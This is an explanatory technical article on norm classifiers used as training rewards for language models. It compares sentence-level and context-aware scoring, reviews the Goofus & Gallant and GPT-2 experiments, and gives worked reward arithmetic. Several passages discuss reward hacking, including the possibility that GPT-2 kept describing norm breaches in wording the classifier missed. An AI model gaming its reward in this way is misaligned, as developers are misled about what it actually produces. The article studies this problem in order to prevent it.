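# Context-aware and sentence-level norm classifiers as rewards for generated text

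## What norm classifiers judge and how their scores become rewards

A norm classifier is a model that labels text as keeping or breaking social norms, or estimates the probability of a breach. Developers can use its output to train a language model. The language model writes text, the classifier scores it, and a training algorithm makes text that scores well more likely. The aim is for the language model to describe crime, cruelty or rudeness less often. Early systems of this kind scored one sentence at a time. Some later systems score a sentence together with the text around it, because whether an act breaks a norm often depends on what the passage has already established.

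### Norms and their classifiers

A norm is an informal rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a sociologist's description of norms as unwritten rules that people are punished and excluded for breaking. Non-normative text describes or performs behaviour that breaks a norm. The term means only that the behaviour departs from what the relevant group expects, not that it is immoral. Toxic language is one kind of non-normative text, but text with no offensive words can also be non-normative, such as a calm sentence about a man forging a friend's signature.

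A classifier needs labelled examples to learn the difference. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues took theirs from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. They collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the two names with pronouns, and labelled each sentence by the character who acted. Their best classifier, a version of the language model BERT, takes a single sentence as input. It correctly labelled 90.8% of the sentences in the half of the corpus they held back for testing. A later paper, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025), adds the task of naming the social principle that an action follows or violates.

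An isolated-sentence classifier's only input is the sentence it judges. The comic's labels are based on the whole cartoon, including the picture, but the classifier gets only the words. Twenty people who labelled sentences from the comic matched the comic's labels 81.8% of the time. The mismatches may arise because the words alone do not always make clear who is misbehaving, or because people disagree about manners.

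### What a single sentence leaves out

A two-sentence story reads, "Lena's guest had warned her that a trace of peanut could kill him. She stirred two spoonfuls of peanut butter into his soup." The second sentence is about cooking when read alone, but after the first it describes something close to attempted murder.

Context can also make a sentence that sounds harmful acceptable. In "The anaesthetist confirmed that the patient was fully asleep. She picked up the blade and cut him open," the second sentence describes surgery, but it would sound like an assault without the first.

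Context here means the text outside the judged sentence, which can be earlier sentences, the prompt the language model is continuing, or earlier turns of a conversation. A sentence is context-sensitive if its correct label changes once the reader knows the context. A context-aware classifier takes some of this context as input.

*What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of such reversals. Setting a fire is fine at a barbecue but not as revenge. Knowing where someone lives is neutral, but it becomes more acceptable if the purpose is to help and less acceptable if it is to spy. The collection pairs 115,000 everyday actions with 266,000 contexts that make an action more acceptable and 312,000 that make it less so. A language model wrote these contexts on request, so the totals do not measure how often reversals occur in ordinary text. One extra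 sentence of context may also not be enough to judge an action, since camping makes a fire more acceptable but camping in a field of dry grass makes it dangerous again.

Frazier and colleagues also tested their classifier on plot summaries. They collected five human labels per item and discarded items on which the labellers disagreed, which left 555 of 900 plot points from a writers' manual and 445 of 800 science-fiction events. Labellers probably disagreed more often about events whose verdict depends on the rest of the story, so accuracy on the remaining items may overstate how well a classifier that reads one sentence at a time performs. Peng and colleagues also noted that protagonists in many stories commit violence for ends that readers approve of, and that judging them requires a broader frame.

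### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those with higher rewards. The system being trained is called the policy. For text, the policy is the language model, which chooses each next piece of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual training loop, which often repeats over thousands or millions of batches. The policy writes a response to a prompt, a reward model scores the response, and the algorithm uses the score to adjust the policy's parameters. Reward models usually predict which answers people prefer, but Lambert notes that any other classification model can fill the role. For example, the reward can be a norm classifier's estimated probability that the text breaks no norm.

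Suppose the policy writes several endings to a story about a lost wallet. The classifier gives 0.9 to an ending in which the finder returns the wallet and 0.2 to one in which she spends the money. The average over all the endings is 0.6. A common form of the algorithm subtracts that average from each score, so the honest ending gets +0.3 and becomes more likely, while the other gets −0.4 and becomes less likely. The policy receives only this number, so if the classifier misreads an ending, the training update is just as strong but in the wrong direction.

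Over many rounds, the policy can learn to produce text that raises the measured reward without the improvement it was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. The standard precaution is to penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model. Developers keep a frozen copy of that model, compare the probability that each model gives to every token (a word or fragment of a word), and subtract from the reward an amount that grows with the gap. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger weight on the penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

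Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model because a reward model is most reliable on text like its training text, which usually came from that starting model. The penalty also slows training and limits how much the policy can learn. Some recent training recipes drop it when a fixed rule supplies the reward, such as a check on the answer to a maths problem. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it with a learned reward model invites reward hacking, and this applies to norm classifiers because they are learned models.

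### Three choices behind the phrase "sentence-level"

Researchers use "sentence-level" to describe three separate design choices for a reward: how much text the classifier takes as input, what unit it labels, and when the training algorithm assigns the reward.

A response-level reward is one score for the whole output, given at its end. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is the usual arrangement, with only the KL penalty spread over the tokens. A per-sentence reward is given after each sentence. The timing of the reward doesn't determine which text the classifier takes as input.

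An experiment on toxic language by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, shows how the choices come apart. The scorer was Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector that returns a number from 0 to 1. After each new sentence, Wu and colleagues ran it on everything the policy had written so far and paid the new sentence for the change. If the text stood at 0.10 and the sentence took it to 0.45, the sentence earned −0.35. This is a difference reward. It pays per sentence, but the scorer reads the whole prefix, meaning all the generated text up to that point. (It did not read the prompt.)

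Most current language models read from left to right, so their internal state at the end of a sentence reflects all the text so far. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) points out that a score taken there applies to the whole prefix, not just that sentence. Subtracting the score at the end of the previous sentence isolates what the new sentence changed.

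For question answering, Wu and colleagues use a factuality scorer that takes the question, the source passages and the complete answer as input, then labels each sentence of the answer separately. Each sentence receives a reward of +1 or −1 at its last token. Because the scorer uses the complete answer, a later sentence can affect the label of an earlier one, and the rewards can't be computed until the policy has finished generating.

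| Reward | Text the scorer reads | Unit it labels | Where the reward falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm reward, Peng and colleagues | One generated sentence | That sentence | On that sentence, which is the whole output |
| Response-level toxicity reward, Wu and colleagues | The whole output | The whole output | At the end of the output |
| Difference reward for toxicity, Wu and colleagues | All sentences generated so far | The text so far | At the end of each sentence |
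| Factuality reward, Wu and colleagues | Question, source passages and whole answer | Each sentence | At the end of each sentence |

In the GPT-2 experiment by Peng and colleagues, the policy wrote only one sentence at a time, so the three choices were equivalent, but they differ for longer outputs. Both toxicity rewards in the table come from a scorer whose input extends beyond the single sentence, so comparing them can show whether rewarding the policy sooner helps, but not whether giving the scorer context helps.

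### Measuring a classifier's mistakes

A false positive is a harmless sentence that the classifier flags as a breach, and a false negative is a breach that it misses. An isolated-sentence classifier risks a false negative on the peanut butter example and a false positive on the surgery example. In training, a false negative rewards the policy for writing a breach, and a false positive punishes it for writing a harmless sentence.

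Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is misleading when breaches are rare. If 20 of 1,000 sentences describe breaches, a classifier that passes every sentence is 98% accurate but catches none of them. A more useful classifier that catches 15 of the 20 but wrongly flags 30 harmless sentences is only 96.5% accurate.

Precision and recall show the difference between the two classifiers. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are breaches, here 15 of 45, or 33%. Recall is the share of breaches that the classifier flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either is low. It is 0.46 for the useful classifier and zero for the one that passes everything. Papers differ on which class they count as "positive". Frazier and colleagues gave that label to Gallant's good behaviour, so their precision and recall do not directly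 measure how well their classifier detects breaches.

Among the scorers that Wu and colleagues trained for question answering, the factuality model had an accuracy of 77.8% and an F1 of 67.5%, while the relevance model, which detects irrelevant or repetitive text, had 69.6% and 68.5%. The factuality model is well ahead on accuracy but slightly behind on F1, probably in large part because factual errors are rarer. On answers from the starting policy, the factuality model found no error in about three-quarters of the sentences, while the relevance model found no problem in only about half of the shorter segments that it labels.

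ROC AUC applies to classifiers that output a probability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen breach gets a higher breach score than a randomly chosen harmless sentence, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It needs no cut-off between "flag" and "pass". Because it does not change with the number of breaches in the sample, a classifier with a high ROC AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when breaches are rare.

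### What a verdict can depend on

Context can mean several kinds of information, and the *Moral Stories* dataset (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) separates them. Crowd workers wrote its 12,000 short stories, each made of seven sentences with fixed roles.

| Part of the story | Joe's case |
|---|---|
| Norm | People should attend the funerals of family members |
| Situation | Joe's father has died and the funeral is in the morning |
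| Intention | Joe wants to remember his father |
| Moral action | He attends with his mother and other relatives |
| Moral consequence | Being with the family supports him |
| Immoral action | He stays at home with old photographs during the service |
| Immoral consequence | His mother refuses to speak to him for a week |

Looking at old photographs is harmless in itself, but Joe breaks a norm because he ought to be somewhere else. The sentence mentions the service, so a classifier that sees only that sentence would have a clue. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces another of the stories, in which a man puts up an electric fence to keep out intruders. The classifier would have less evidence there, because only the situation mentions that his children play in that yard.

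Emelin and colleagues measured how much each kind of information helps a classifier. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to label actions as moral or immoral, giving it progressively more of the story. Every story has one action of each kind, so guessing would score 50%. They used three demanding test sets: one with unfamiliar norms, one without telltale words, and one in which the two actions have similar wording. Accuracy was 79% to 84% with the action alone, 87% to 92% with the norm added, 90% to 93% with the situation and intention as well, and 99% with the consequence too.

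The last jump is the least informative. The workers tended to give good actions happy results and bad actions unhappy ones, so the classifier could succeed by detecting whether the consequence was happy. The consequence also comes after the action, so a scorer can use it when judging the complete output but not when judging only the prefix that ends with the action sentence.

The norm brought the next largest gain, but ordinary text rarely states the relevant norm, so a classifier has to supply it. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) makes this a separate task. A model receives the situation, the intention and the two actions, and must write the norm that distinguishes the actions.

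These accuracies do not carry over directly to generated text. Emelin and colleagues told the workers to avoid charged words such as "steal" when writing actions, which removes clues that everyday prose would contain. Nearly all the workers lived in the United States, and half of the actions were written to violate a norm.

A model that reads the context may still weigh it differently than people do. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 language models moral dilemmas and then changed a detail, such as making anonymous hostages the reader's own family. Most of the changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action. In a small survey, 132 people shifted too, but close relationships moved them most, by about 12 points, while most of the models reacted most strongly to an explicit statement of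 the benefits of breaking the rule. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not predict its agreement with them on how much a new detail should change the verdict.

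## Training GPT-2 with a classifier that reads one sentence at a time

In 2019 Frazier and colleagues trained a classifier on *Goofus & Gallant*. A year later Peng and colleagues used the classifier to train GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to write less non-normative text. Both groups acknowledged that a classifier of this kind ignores everything outside the sentence it labels. It is hard to tell from their results how much this matters, because their tests were poorly suited to revealing it.

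### What the classifier learned from the comic

Frazier and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy from 61.4% to 90.8% by training it on half of the comic's sentences, about 690. A convolutional network, an older design built to detect whether a text is positive or negative, reached 75.4%, and the 20 people scored 81.8%.

BERT may have outscored the people without being a better judge of manners. The correct answer was whichever label the comic implied, and BERT could learn the comic's habits of phrasing from hundreds of labelled examples. Frazier and colleagues do not report giving the people any such practice. The people also erred mostly by being too strict. When they called an act proper, they were right 92.5% of the time, but they recognized only 76.8% of Gallant's acts as proper. These figures imply that they called nearly four proper acts improper for every improper act they called proper.

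Frazier and colleagues then tested the classifier on plot events from *Plotto*, a 1920s writers' manual, and on fan-written summaries of science fiction series such as *Doctor Who* and *Star Trek*. Without further training, BERT scored 74.1% on *Plotto* and 65.0% on the science fiction. This is little or no better than giving every item the more common label, which would score roughly 74% to 75% on *Plotto* and about 63% on the science fiction, as the precision and recall in the paper imply. After also training on labelled examples of each kind of fiction, BERT scored 83.8% on *Plotto* and 87.4% on the science fiction.

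### The items that the raters disagreed about

These accuracies cover only the sentences on which people mostly agreed, and the two test sets had different rules for agreement. Frazier and colleagues first cut the *Plotto* list from 1,462 plot points to 900 by removing those with openly racist or misogynistic content. They then dropped any plot point on which more than one of the five labellers dissented. They dropped a science-fiction event if even one labeller dissented. In all, they discarded 700 of the 1,700 labelled items, or 41%.

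The filter guards against careless crowd workers and removes items that cannot be marked right or wrong because they have no agreed label. It also removes ambiguous sentences more often than clear ones. For example, on reading "He broke the lock and went inside," one worker may imagine a burglar and another a man rescuing a child from a fire. If each of the five workers is equally likely to choose either label, the science-fiction rule, which requires all five to agree, keeps only about 6% of such sentences. If a sentence is so clear that each worker has a 95% chance of giving the obvious label, the same rule keeps 77% of them. The less strict *Plotto* rule keeps about 38% of the ambiguous sentences and 98% of the clear ones.

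The filter keeps context-sensitive sentences that look harmless on their own. Five people who read only "She stirred two spoonfuls of peanut butter into his soup" will all call it harmless, so the sentence stays in the test set with that label. A classifier that agrees is scored as correct, even if the story has said that the guest is allergic to peanuts. The filter therefore removes many of the sentences that obviously depend on context, but less obvious cases remain in the test set with labels that don't take the context into account.

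Frazier and colleagues gave the workers some guidance about context. They asked them to consider whether the behaviour in *Plotto* would be surprising in its context, and to judge the science fiction by the standards of its fictional universe. Many plot points also include some background, such as one in which a heavily indebted man forges a friend's name to save himself. But neither instruction included the story's earlier events. Frazier and colleagues wrote that whether an event is appropriate may depend on the events before it, and listed the classifier's inability to use those events as a limitation.

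### How the label entered GPT-2's training

Peng and colleagues turned the classifier into a training signal in four steps:

1. GPT-2 receives a prompt and writes a continuation.
2. The program cuts the continuation at the first punctuation mark, which leaves one sentence or, if the mark is a comma, part of one.
3. The classifier labels that piece of text 0 or 1. The prompt is not part of its input.
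4. The label changes the size of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

The label is binary, so a sentence the classifier barely rejects has the same effect as one it rejects with near certainty. The label also applies equally to every word, so in "He forged his friend's signature", "his" receives the same adjustment as "forged".

The ordinary loss on a word is small when the model thought that word likely and large when it did not. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the target word *y*, the loss is

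*ℓ*(*y*) = −log *p*(*y*).

Peng and colleagues add a term *u*(*s*), which depends on the classifier's label for the generated sentence *s* and is proportional to the word loss. With *c*(*s*) for the factor that the label sets, their two equations amount to

*u*(*s*) = *c*(*s*) · *ℓ*(*y*)

new loss = *ℓ*(*y*) + *u*(*s*) = (1 + *c*(*s*)) · *ℓ*(*y*).

The classifier therefore multiplies the loss. If GPT-2 gives the target word a probability of 0.2, the ordinary loss is 1.61. When *c*(*s*) is 0.5, the loss becomes 2.41, and the training step is one and a half times as strong but still makes the target word more likely. The step makes the word less likely only when *c*(*s*) is below −1, because the multiplier is then negative.

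How this affects non-normative text depends on the target word *y*, which the paper doesn't clearly define. Peng and colleagues call *y* the "ground truth", which normally means the next word in a human-written text. But *s* is a sentence that GPT-2 has just generated, so it has no ground truth of that kind.

If *y* is the word that GPT-2 generated, the method is ordinary policy-gradient reinforcement learning, as the paper says. The punishment then needs a negative multiplier, because a larger positive one would train GPT-2 to repeat the sentences that the classifier rejected.

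If *y* is instead the next word in the original corpus, a larger multiplier makes sense as it stands, because each rejected sentence trains GPT-2 more strongly towards what a human author wrote at that point. The classifier would then control only the strength of ordinary training on the corpus, and the method would reduce non-normative text only where the corpus contains less of it than GPT-2's output. That condition is plausible for gentle everyday stories but less so for summaries of space battles.

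The measured rates did fall, so the program presumably moved GPT-2 in the intended direction. But anyone reproducing the experiment from the equations would have to choose between the two readings, and the choice affects the explanation of the result. Under the corpus reading, some of the improvement could come from extra training on human-written text, with little contribution from the classifier.

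### What happened to the generated text

Peng and colleagues tested the method on five data sets, using both the classifier and human raters. They report that it cut non-normative text by 27% to 61%, depending on the data set. They also found the classifier 81% to 90% accurate on generated text, judged against human labels.

The science-fiction results show how much depends on who does the counting.

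| Who judged the generated text | Non-normative before training | Non-normative after training | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 35.11% | 15.79% | 19.3 | 55% |
| Human raters | 26.58% | 18.27% | 8.3 | 31% |

Training reduced non-normative text by more than half according to the classifier, but by less than a third according to human raters. The human figure deserves more weight because GPT-2 was trained on the classifier's labels, so the classifier's count would be expected to fall even if the text had improved only a little.

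The human percentages correspond to 80 and 55 sentences out of 301. Treating each sentence as an independent observation gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of roughly 2 to 15 percentage points, or 7% to 49% in relative terms. So the raters probably did see a real improvement, but its size is very uncertain. The uncertainty is greater still if several sentences continued the same prompt or if a few raters supplied most of the labels.

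Some of the paper's other test sets had only 50 sentences, which is too few for most purposes. If the non-normative share fell from 30% to 15% in samples of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about −1 to 31 percentage points, so even a halving could be due to chance.

The fall measured by the classifier was 11 points larger than the fall measured by human judges, but it is harder to tell whether this difference is real. Neither of the classifier's percentages corresponds to a whole number of sentences out of 301, so the classifier probably scored a different set or a different number of sentences. If it scored about 300, and the two sets of judgments were independent, the interval for the difference would be about 1.5 to 20.5 points. If it scored only about 100, the interval would include zero.

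Suppose, though, that the gap is real. Better text alone cannot explain it. Let *h* be the share of sentences that the raters call breaches, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless sentences that it wrongly flags. The classifier's total is then

flagged share = *r* · *h* + *f* · (1 − *h*).

If training lowers *h* without changing *r* or *f*, the share of text the classifier flags falls by (*r* − *f*) times the fall in *h*. Since *r* − *f* cannot exceed 1, the classifier's share can fall by at most as much as the human share, which fell by 8.3 points. The classifier's share fell by 19.3 points, so its error rates must have changed too.

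The levels in the table are consistent with this. Before training, the classifier flagged 8.5 points more text than the raters did, and afterwards it flagged 2.5 points less, so its errors shifted from mostly false alarms to mostly missed breaches. GPT-2 may have stopped writing harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly flagged, perhaps ones about weapons or battles, which would make the stories blander but do no other damage. Or it may have kept describing breaches in words that the classifier does not flag, which would be a form of reward hacking. Telling these explanations apart would require the classifier's label and the human label for each sentence, before and after training, rather than just the totals.

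The reported accuracy of 81% to 90% is consistent with either explanation. It means the classifier mislabels 10 to 19 sentences in every 100. The raters found about 27 breaches per 100 in GPT-2's science fiction before training and 18 afterwards, so the classifier's errors can be as numerous as the breaches that remain.

### Whether the raters saw the prompt

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may miss sentences that look normative only out of context. Human raters could have shown how often that happened, but only if they saw the context too. The paper describes them as labelling continuation sentences and doesn't mention them seeing the prompts.

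If the human raters saw only the continuations, they lacked the same context as the classifier. Suppose the prompt establishes the guest's peanut allergy and GPT-2 continues with a sentence about the peanut butter in the soup. Both the classifier and the raters would accept the sentence, and it would count as a success. In the surgery example, both may instead count a harmless continuation as a breach, and their agreement would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

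The fall from 26.58% to 18.27% is therefore evidence about sentences that look bad on their own. It does not establish how many continuations broke a norm when read with the prompt, before or after training. Training might have reduced those too, since a model that avoids violent wording will often avoid violent events, or it might have left them unchanged. Peng and colleagues could have tested this by showing the same continuations, with their prompts, to a second group of raters. Comparing the two groups' labels would have measured how much the prompt changed the raters' judgments.

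### The same classifier in text games

The next experiment used the classifier where context mattered more. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play three small text-based games. In one, the agent is a superhero who has to stop a bank robbery. It can beat an informant and shoot the robbers, or take a longer route by doing the informant a favour and persuading the robbers to surrender. At each step the classifier scored a one-sentence description of the action, with no information about the state of the game.

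In one version of the training, the agent's reward was the game's own reward multiplied by the difference between the classifier's normative and non-normative scores. An agent trained only on the game's reward learned the short, violent route, while agents whose reward included the classifier's score almost always took the peaceful one. A classifier that reads one sentence at a time can therefore steer behaviour, at least in a small world where the developers wrote the good and bad routes in advance.

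The scores themselves were often strange. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action, and the averages over those descriptions include the following.

| Action | Average normative score | Average non-normative score |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
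| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

On these averages, walking south scored worse than beating an informant, and mocking people scored fairly well. Missing context only partly explains these results. The classifier had trained only on the comic, which has no bank robberies, and some workers had used charged language to describe neutral actions such as "go", "wait" and "look".

The wording of the descriptions alone could change what the agent learned. Al Nahian and colleagues trained separate agents on each of the three sets of descriptions and kept everything else the same, including the actions and their consequences. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred the good actions. With the third, the classifier gave some actions the opposite of the intended label, and the agent learned a mixture of good and bad actions. A language model has far more freedom than these agents did, because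 it chooses its own wording as well as the events it describes.

Al Nahian and colleagues also tried a version of the loss from the GPT-2 experiment on game-playing agents. They report that these agents "generally struggled to converge", meaning they did not settle on a stable way of playing. Games differ enough from text generation that this failure does not show a fault in the original method, but it was the group's only later trial of that loss.

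### What later work on the comic added

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues returned to the comic in *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022) to ask which principle, such as cleanliness or patience, each action followed or broke. They gave annotators the drawing, a written description of the scene and the words from the panel, but didn't reveal which boy was acting. They collected 900 annotations and again dropped those where the annotators could not agree with the comic's own label, which left 772. About one in seven failed this check even with the picture available, so missing context can't account for all the disagreement about these sentences. Some of it must come from the drawings, the annotators or the norms themselves.

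Frazier (2022) argued in a doctoral proposal, *Learning Social Norms from Stories*, that one-off events are not enough to judge how someone behaves. To address this limitation, Frazier proposed studying normativity across sequences of events.

The 2025 paper *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* uses the same 1,387 texts and adds 819 of the drawings, along with labels from a list of 27 social principles. A newly trained BERT reached 94.05% on the text alone, up from 90.8% in 2019, though it had 832 training sentences compared with about 690 for the earlier model. A standard sentiment classifier, which detects whether a text sounds positive or negative, scored only 62.46% on the same test, so sentiment alone does not explain BERT's accuracy.

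The drawings allow a direct test of whether information from outside the sentence helps. On the part of the corpus that has them, the best classifier with text alone scored 72.90%, the best with the drawing alone 72.26%, and one with both 76.77%. We would expect this pattern if the drawing supplies missing context, but the evidence is thin. The percentages correspond to 113, 112 and 119 correct answers out of 155 (the paper lists 164 test items), so adding the drawing to the text gained six items. Unlike earlier sentences in a story, a drawing also shows the act itself, including faces and posture, so it can reveal who is misbehaving without showing what happened before.

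The difference between the two text-only results, 94.05% on the full corpus and 72.90% on the part with drawings, is larger and odder. The part with drawings had 655 training items, only 177 fewer than the full corpus. That reduction seems too small to cause a 21-point drop, which the paper does not explain. The part with drawings covers only strips from 2001 onwards, which may be harder to classify, or the full corpus may contain repeated phrasing that makes its test easier. Until the cause is known, the 94% is doubtful evidence of how well the classifier handles unfamiliar sentences, even from the same comic.

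Written descriptions of the scene did not help classifiers identify the principle that best fit an action. A classifier given only the action text chose the right principle 52.90% of the time, and one also given the scene description did so 52.26% of the time, a difference of one item. The paper suggests that the descriptions were long and full of irrelevant detail, which made the useful parts harder to pick out. Both classifiers' input already included whether the action followed or broke a principle, so the experiment does not show whether the descriptions would have helped them decide this.

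Some sentences are hard to classify even with the surrounding text, because they mix right and wrong behavior. In one panel, a boy tells his father that he thinks he broke the camera and that he is sorry. Breaking the camera was wrong and owning up was right, but the classifier has to give the whole sentence a single label.

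## What a reward that ignores context can and cannot express

Peng and colleagues' classifier scores each sentence without the prompt, so a sentence gets the same score whatever prompt it follows. More training data might have corrected many of the classifier's mistakes, but not those that depend on the prompt.

Suppose that in 80% of the passages containing the sentence "She read the diary", the diary is her own, and in the other 20% it is her sister's and she reads it without permission. A breach should score −1 and acceptable behaviour 0.

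### Four ways to score the same passage

Let *x* be the prompt and *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ the sentences the policy writes. Let *f* be an isolated-sentence classifier and *g* a context-aware classifier that also reads everything before the sentence. A third kind of scorer rates all the text so far. Let *F*ᵢ be its score for the prompt and the first *i* sentences, so *F*₀ is the score of the prompt alone and *F*ₙ is the score of the complete text.

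| Reward | Total for the passage |
|---|---|
| Isolated sentence scores | *f*(*s*₁) + *f*(*s*₂) + … + *f*(*s*ₙ) |
| Scores conditioned on the prefix | *g*(*s*₁; *x*) + *g*(*s*₂; *x*, *s*₁) + … + *g*(*s*ₙ; *x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁) |
| Difference rewards | (*F*₁ − *F*₀) + (*F*₂ − *F*₁) + … + (*F*ₙ − *F*ₙ₋₁) |
| Response-level reward | *F*ₙ |

A passage can name the diary's owner before the character reads it or reveal the owner afterwards, as in "The name on the first page was her sister's." The next table gives the total for each case. These totals hold if every scorer is as accurate as its input allows and outputs minus the probability of a breach, and if the sentences about ownership are harmless in themselves.

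| Reward | Her own, stated before | Her sister's, stated before | Her own, revealed after | Her sister's, revealed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated sentence scores | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Scores conditioned on the prefix | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Difference rewards | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Response-level reward | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Conditioning scores on the prefix solves the problem only when the relevant context comes first. If the owner's name comes after the act, the classifier has already scored the act without it, and the best estimate at that point is −0.2, the same score an isolated-sentence classifier would give.

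### What isolated scores cannot separate

The passages "Her sister gave her permission. She read the diary." and "She read the diary. Her sister gave her permission." contain the same two sentences, but in the second she reads the diary before she has permission. A reward that scores each sentence in isolation and adds the scores gives both passages the same total, so any threshold on that total flags both or neither. New training data can change the sentence scores, but the two totals remain equal.

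A threshold on the total of the sentence scores can capture some norms that depend on a combination of sentences. Suppose the classifier gives −1 to "The diary was her sister's" and −1 to "She read the diary". A rule that flags totals of −2 or lower then catches exactly the passages with both. But this works only if the reward is the flag. If the reward is the total, the policy also loses a point for a passage in which she reads her own diary. The method also fails when the prompt names the diary's owner, because the classifier never scores the prompt.

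If a reward scores each sentence in isolation and adds the scores, no threshold on the total can separate passages that follow a norm such as keeping promises from passages that break it. Take two openings, "She had promised to read the diary" and "She had promised to leave the diary shut", and two endings, "She read the diary" and "She left the diary shut". Two of the four possible passages keep the promise and two break it. The two that keep it together contain each of the four sentences once, and so do the two that break it, so both pairs have the same combined score. But if both passages that keep the promise scored above the threshold and both that break it scored at or below it, the first pair would have a higher combined score.

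A reward that scores each sentence in isolation can express any norm whose breach can be judged from the sentence alone. "She secretly read her sister's diary" includes the context that matters, and a slur is usually a breach wherever it occurs. How much the limitation matters therefore depends on how often real sentences leave out the context needed to judge them, as "She read the diary" does.

An experiment on factual accuracy shows that the order of events can change what a text implies. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) split each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and used a language model to write them up as a smooth story. Every event still matched the source, but the new order could imply a false cause. In one example, a woman's outing with another man seems to provoke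 violence that happened before it.

FactScore, a method that checks one small fact at a time, distinguished the true summaries from the shuffled ones with an ROC AUC of 50.45%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o-mini, the language model that did FactScore's checking, reached 64.23% when it judged the whole text at once. Access to the whole text was not enough by itself, since the three smallest models given it stayed within a point of 50%. The rewriting probably left clues in the wording as well as changing the order, since ROUGE-1, a simple measure of how many words two texts share, reached 53.96%. Those clues may explain why methods that check one sentence at a time reached up to 56.63%, despite the argument above.

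### The best score for an ambiguous sentence

If an isolated-sentence classifier must give "She read the diary" a yes-or-no label, "acceptable" is the most accurate choice. It is right 80% of the time but misses every breach. Labeling the sentence "breach" would catch them all but be wrong 80% of the time, so it is better only if a missed breach is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

A classifier can also output a probability, and the best probability for the diary sentence is 0.2. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when a scorer's input lacks "hidden context", meaning information that affects people's judgments, a model trained by least-squares regression converges to the average over the hidden cases. More data would therefore bring the sentence's breach score closer to 0.2 in every passage, even though the right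 score is 0 in some passages and 1 in others.

The result can be worse if the scorer learns from comparisons, as most reward models do. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such a scorer ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an option to the alternatives. Suppose slamming a door always deserves −0.1. Reading the diary deserves −0.2 on average, so a regression model would rank it below slamming the door. But people who know whose diary it is will prefer reading it to slamming the door in 80% of passages. If these are the only two options, a scorer trained on those preferences without the context will rank reading the diary higher, because reading it is a serious breach in only the other 20%.

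### What training does with each score

Unlike the isolated-sentence classifier, the policy does take the prompt as input, so it could learn to behave differently in the two contexts. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on the reward. With a KL penalty, training tries to maximize

average reward − *β* · KL(policy, starting model),

where *β* is the weight on the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that achieves the maximum:

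new probability = old probability × exp(reward / *β*) / *Z*.

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that this formula gives the best policy, *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the objective as *β* log *Z* minus *β* times the KL divergence between the policy and the formula. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well. The formula is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes.

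Suppose now that the prompt names the diary's owner. The starting model continues with "She read the diary" half of the time and otherwise with something harmless, and *β* is 0.5. When the diary is her sister's, a context-aware reward of −1 multiplies the probability of reading by exp(−1/0.5), or 0.135, before the division by *Z*. The new probability is

0.5 × 0.135 / (0.5 × 0.135 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.12.

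When the diary is her own, the reward is 0 and the probability stays at 0.5. A score of −0.2, assigned without context, lowers the probability to about 0.40 in both contexts. A yes-or-no label assigned without context leaves the probability unchanged, because the most accurate label is "acceptable".

| Reward | Probability of reading her own diary | Probability of reading her sister's | Breaches per 1,000 passages | Harmless readings per 1,000 passages |
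|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 | 400 |
| Context-aware | 0.50 | 0.12 | 24 | 400 |
| Isolated, graded | 0.40 | 0.40 | 80 | 321 |
| Isolated, yes or no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 | 400 |

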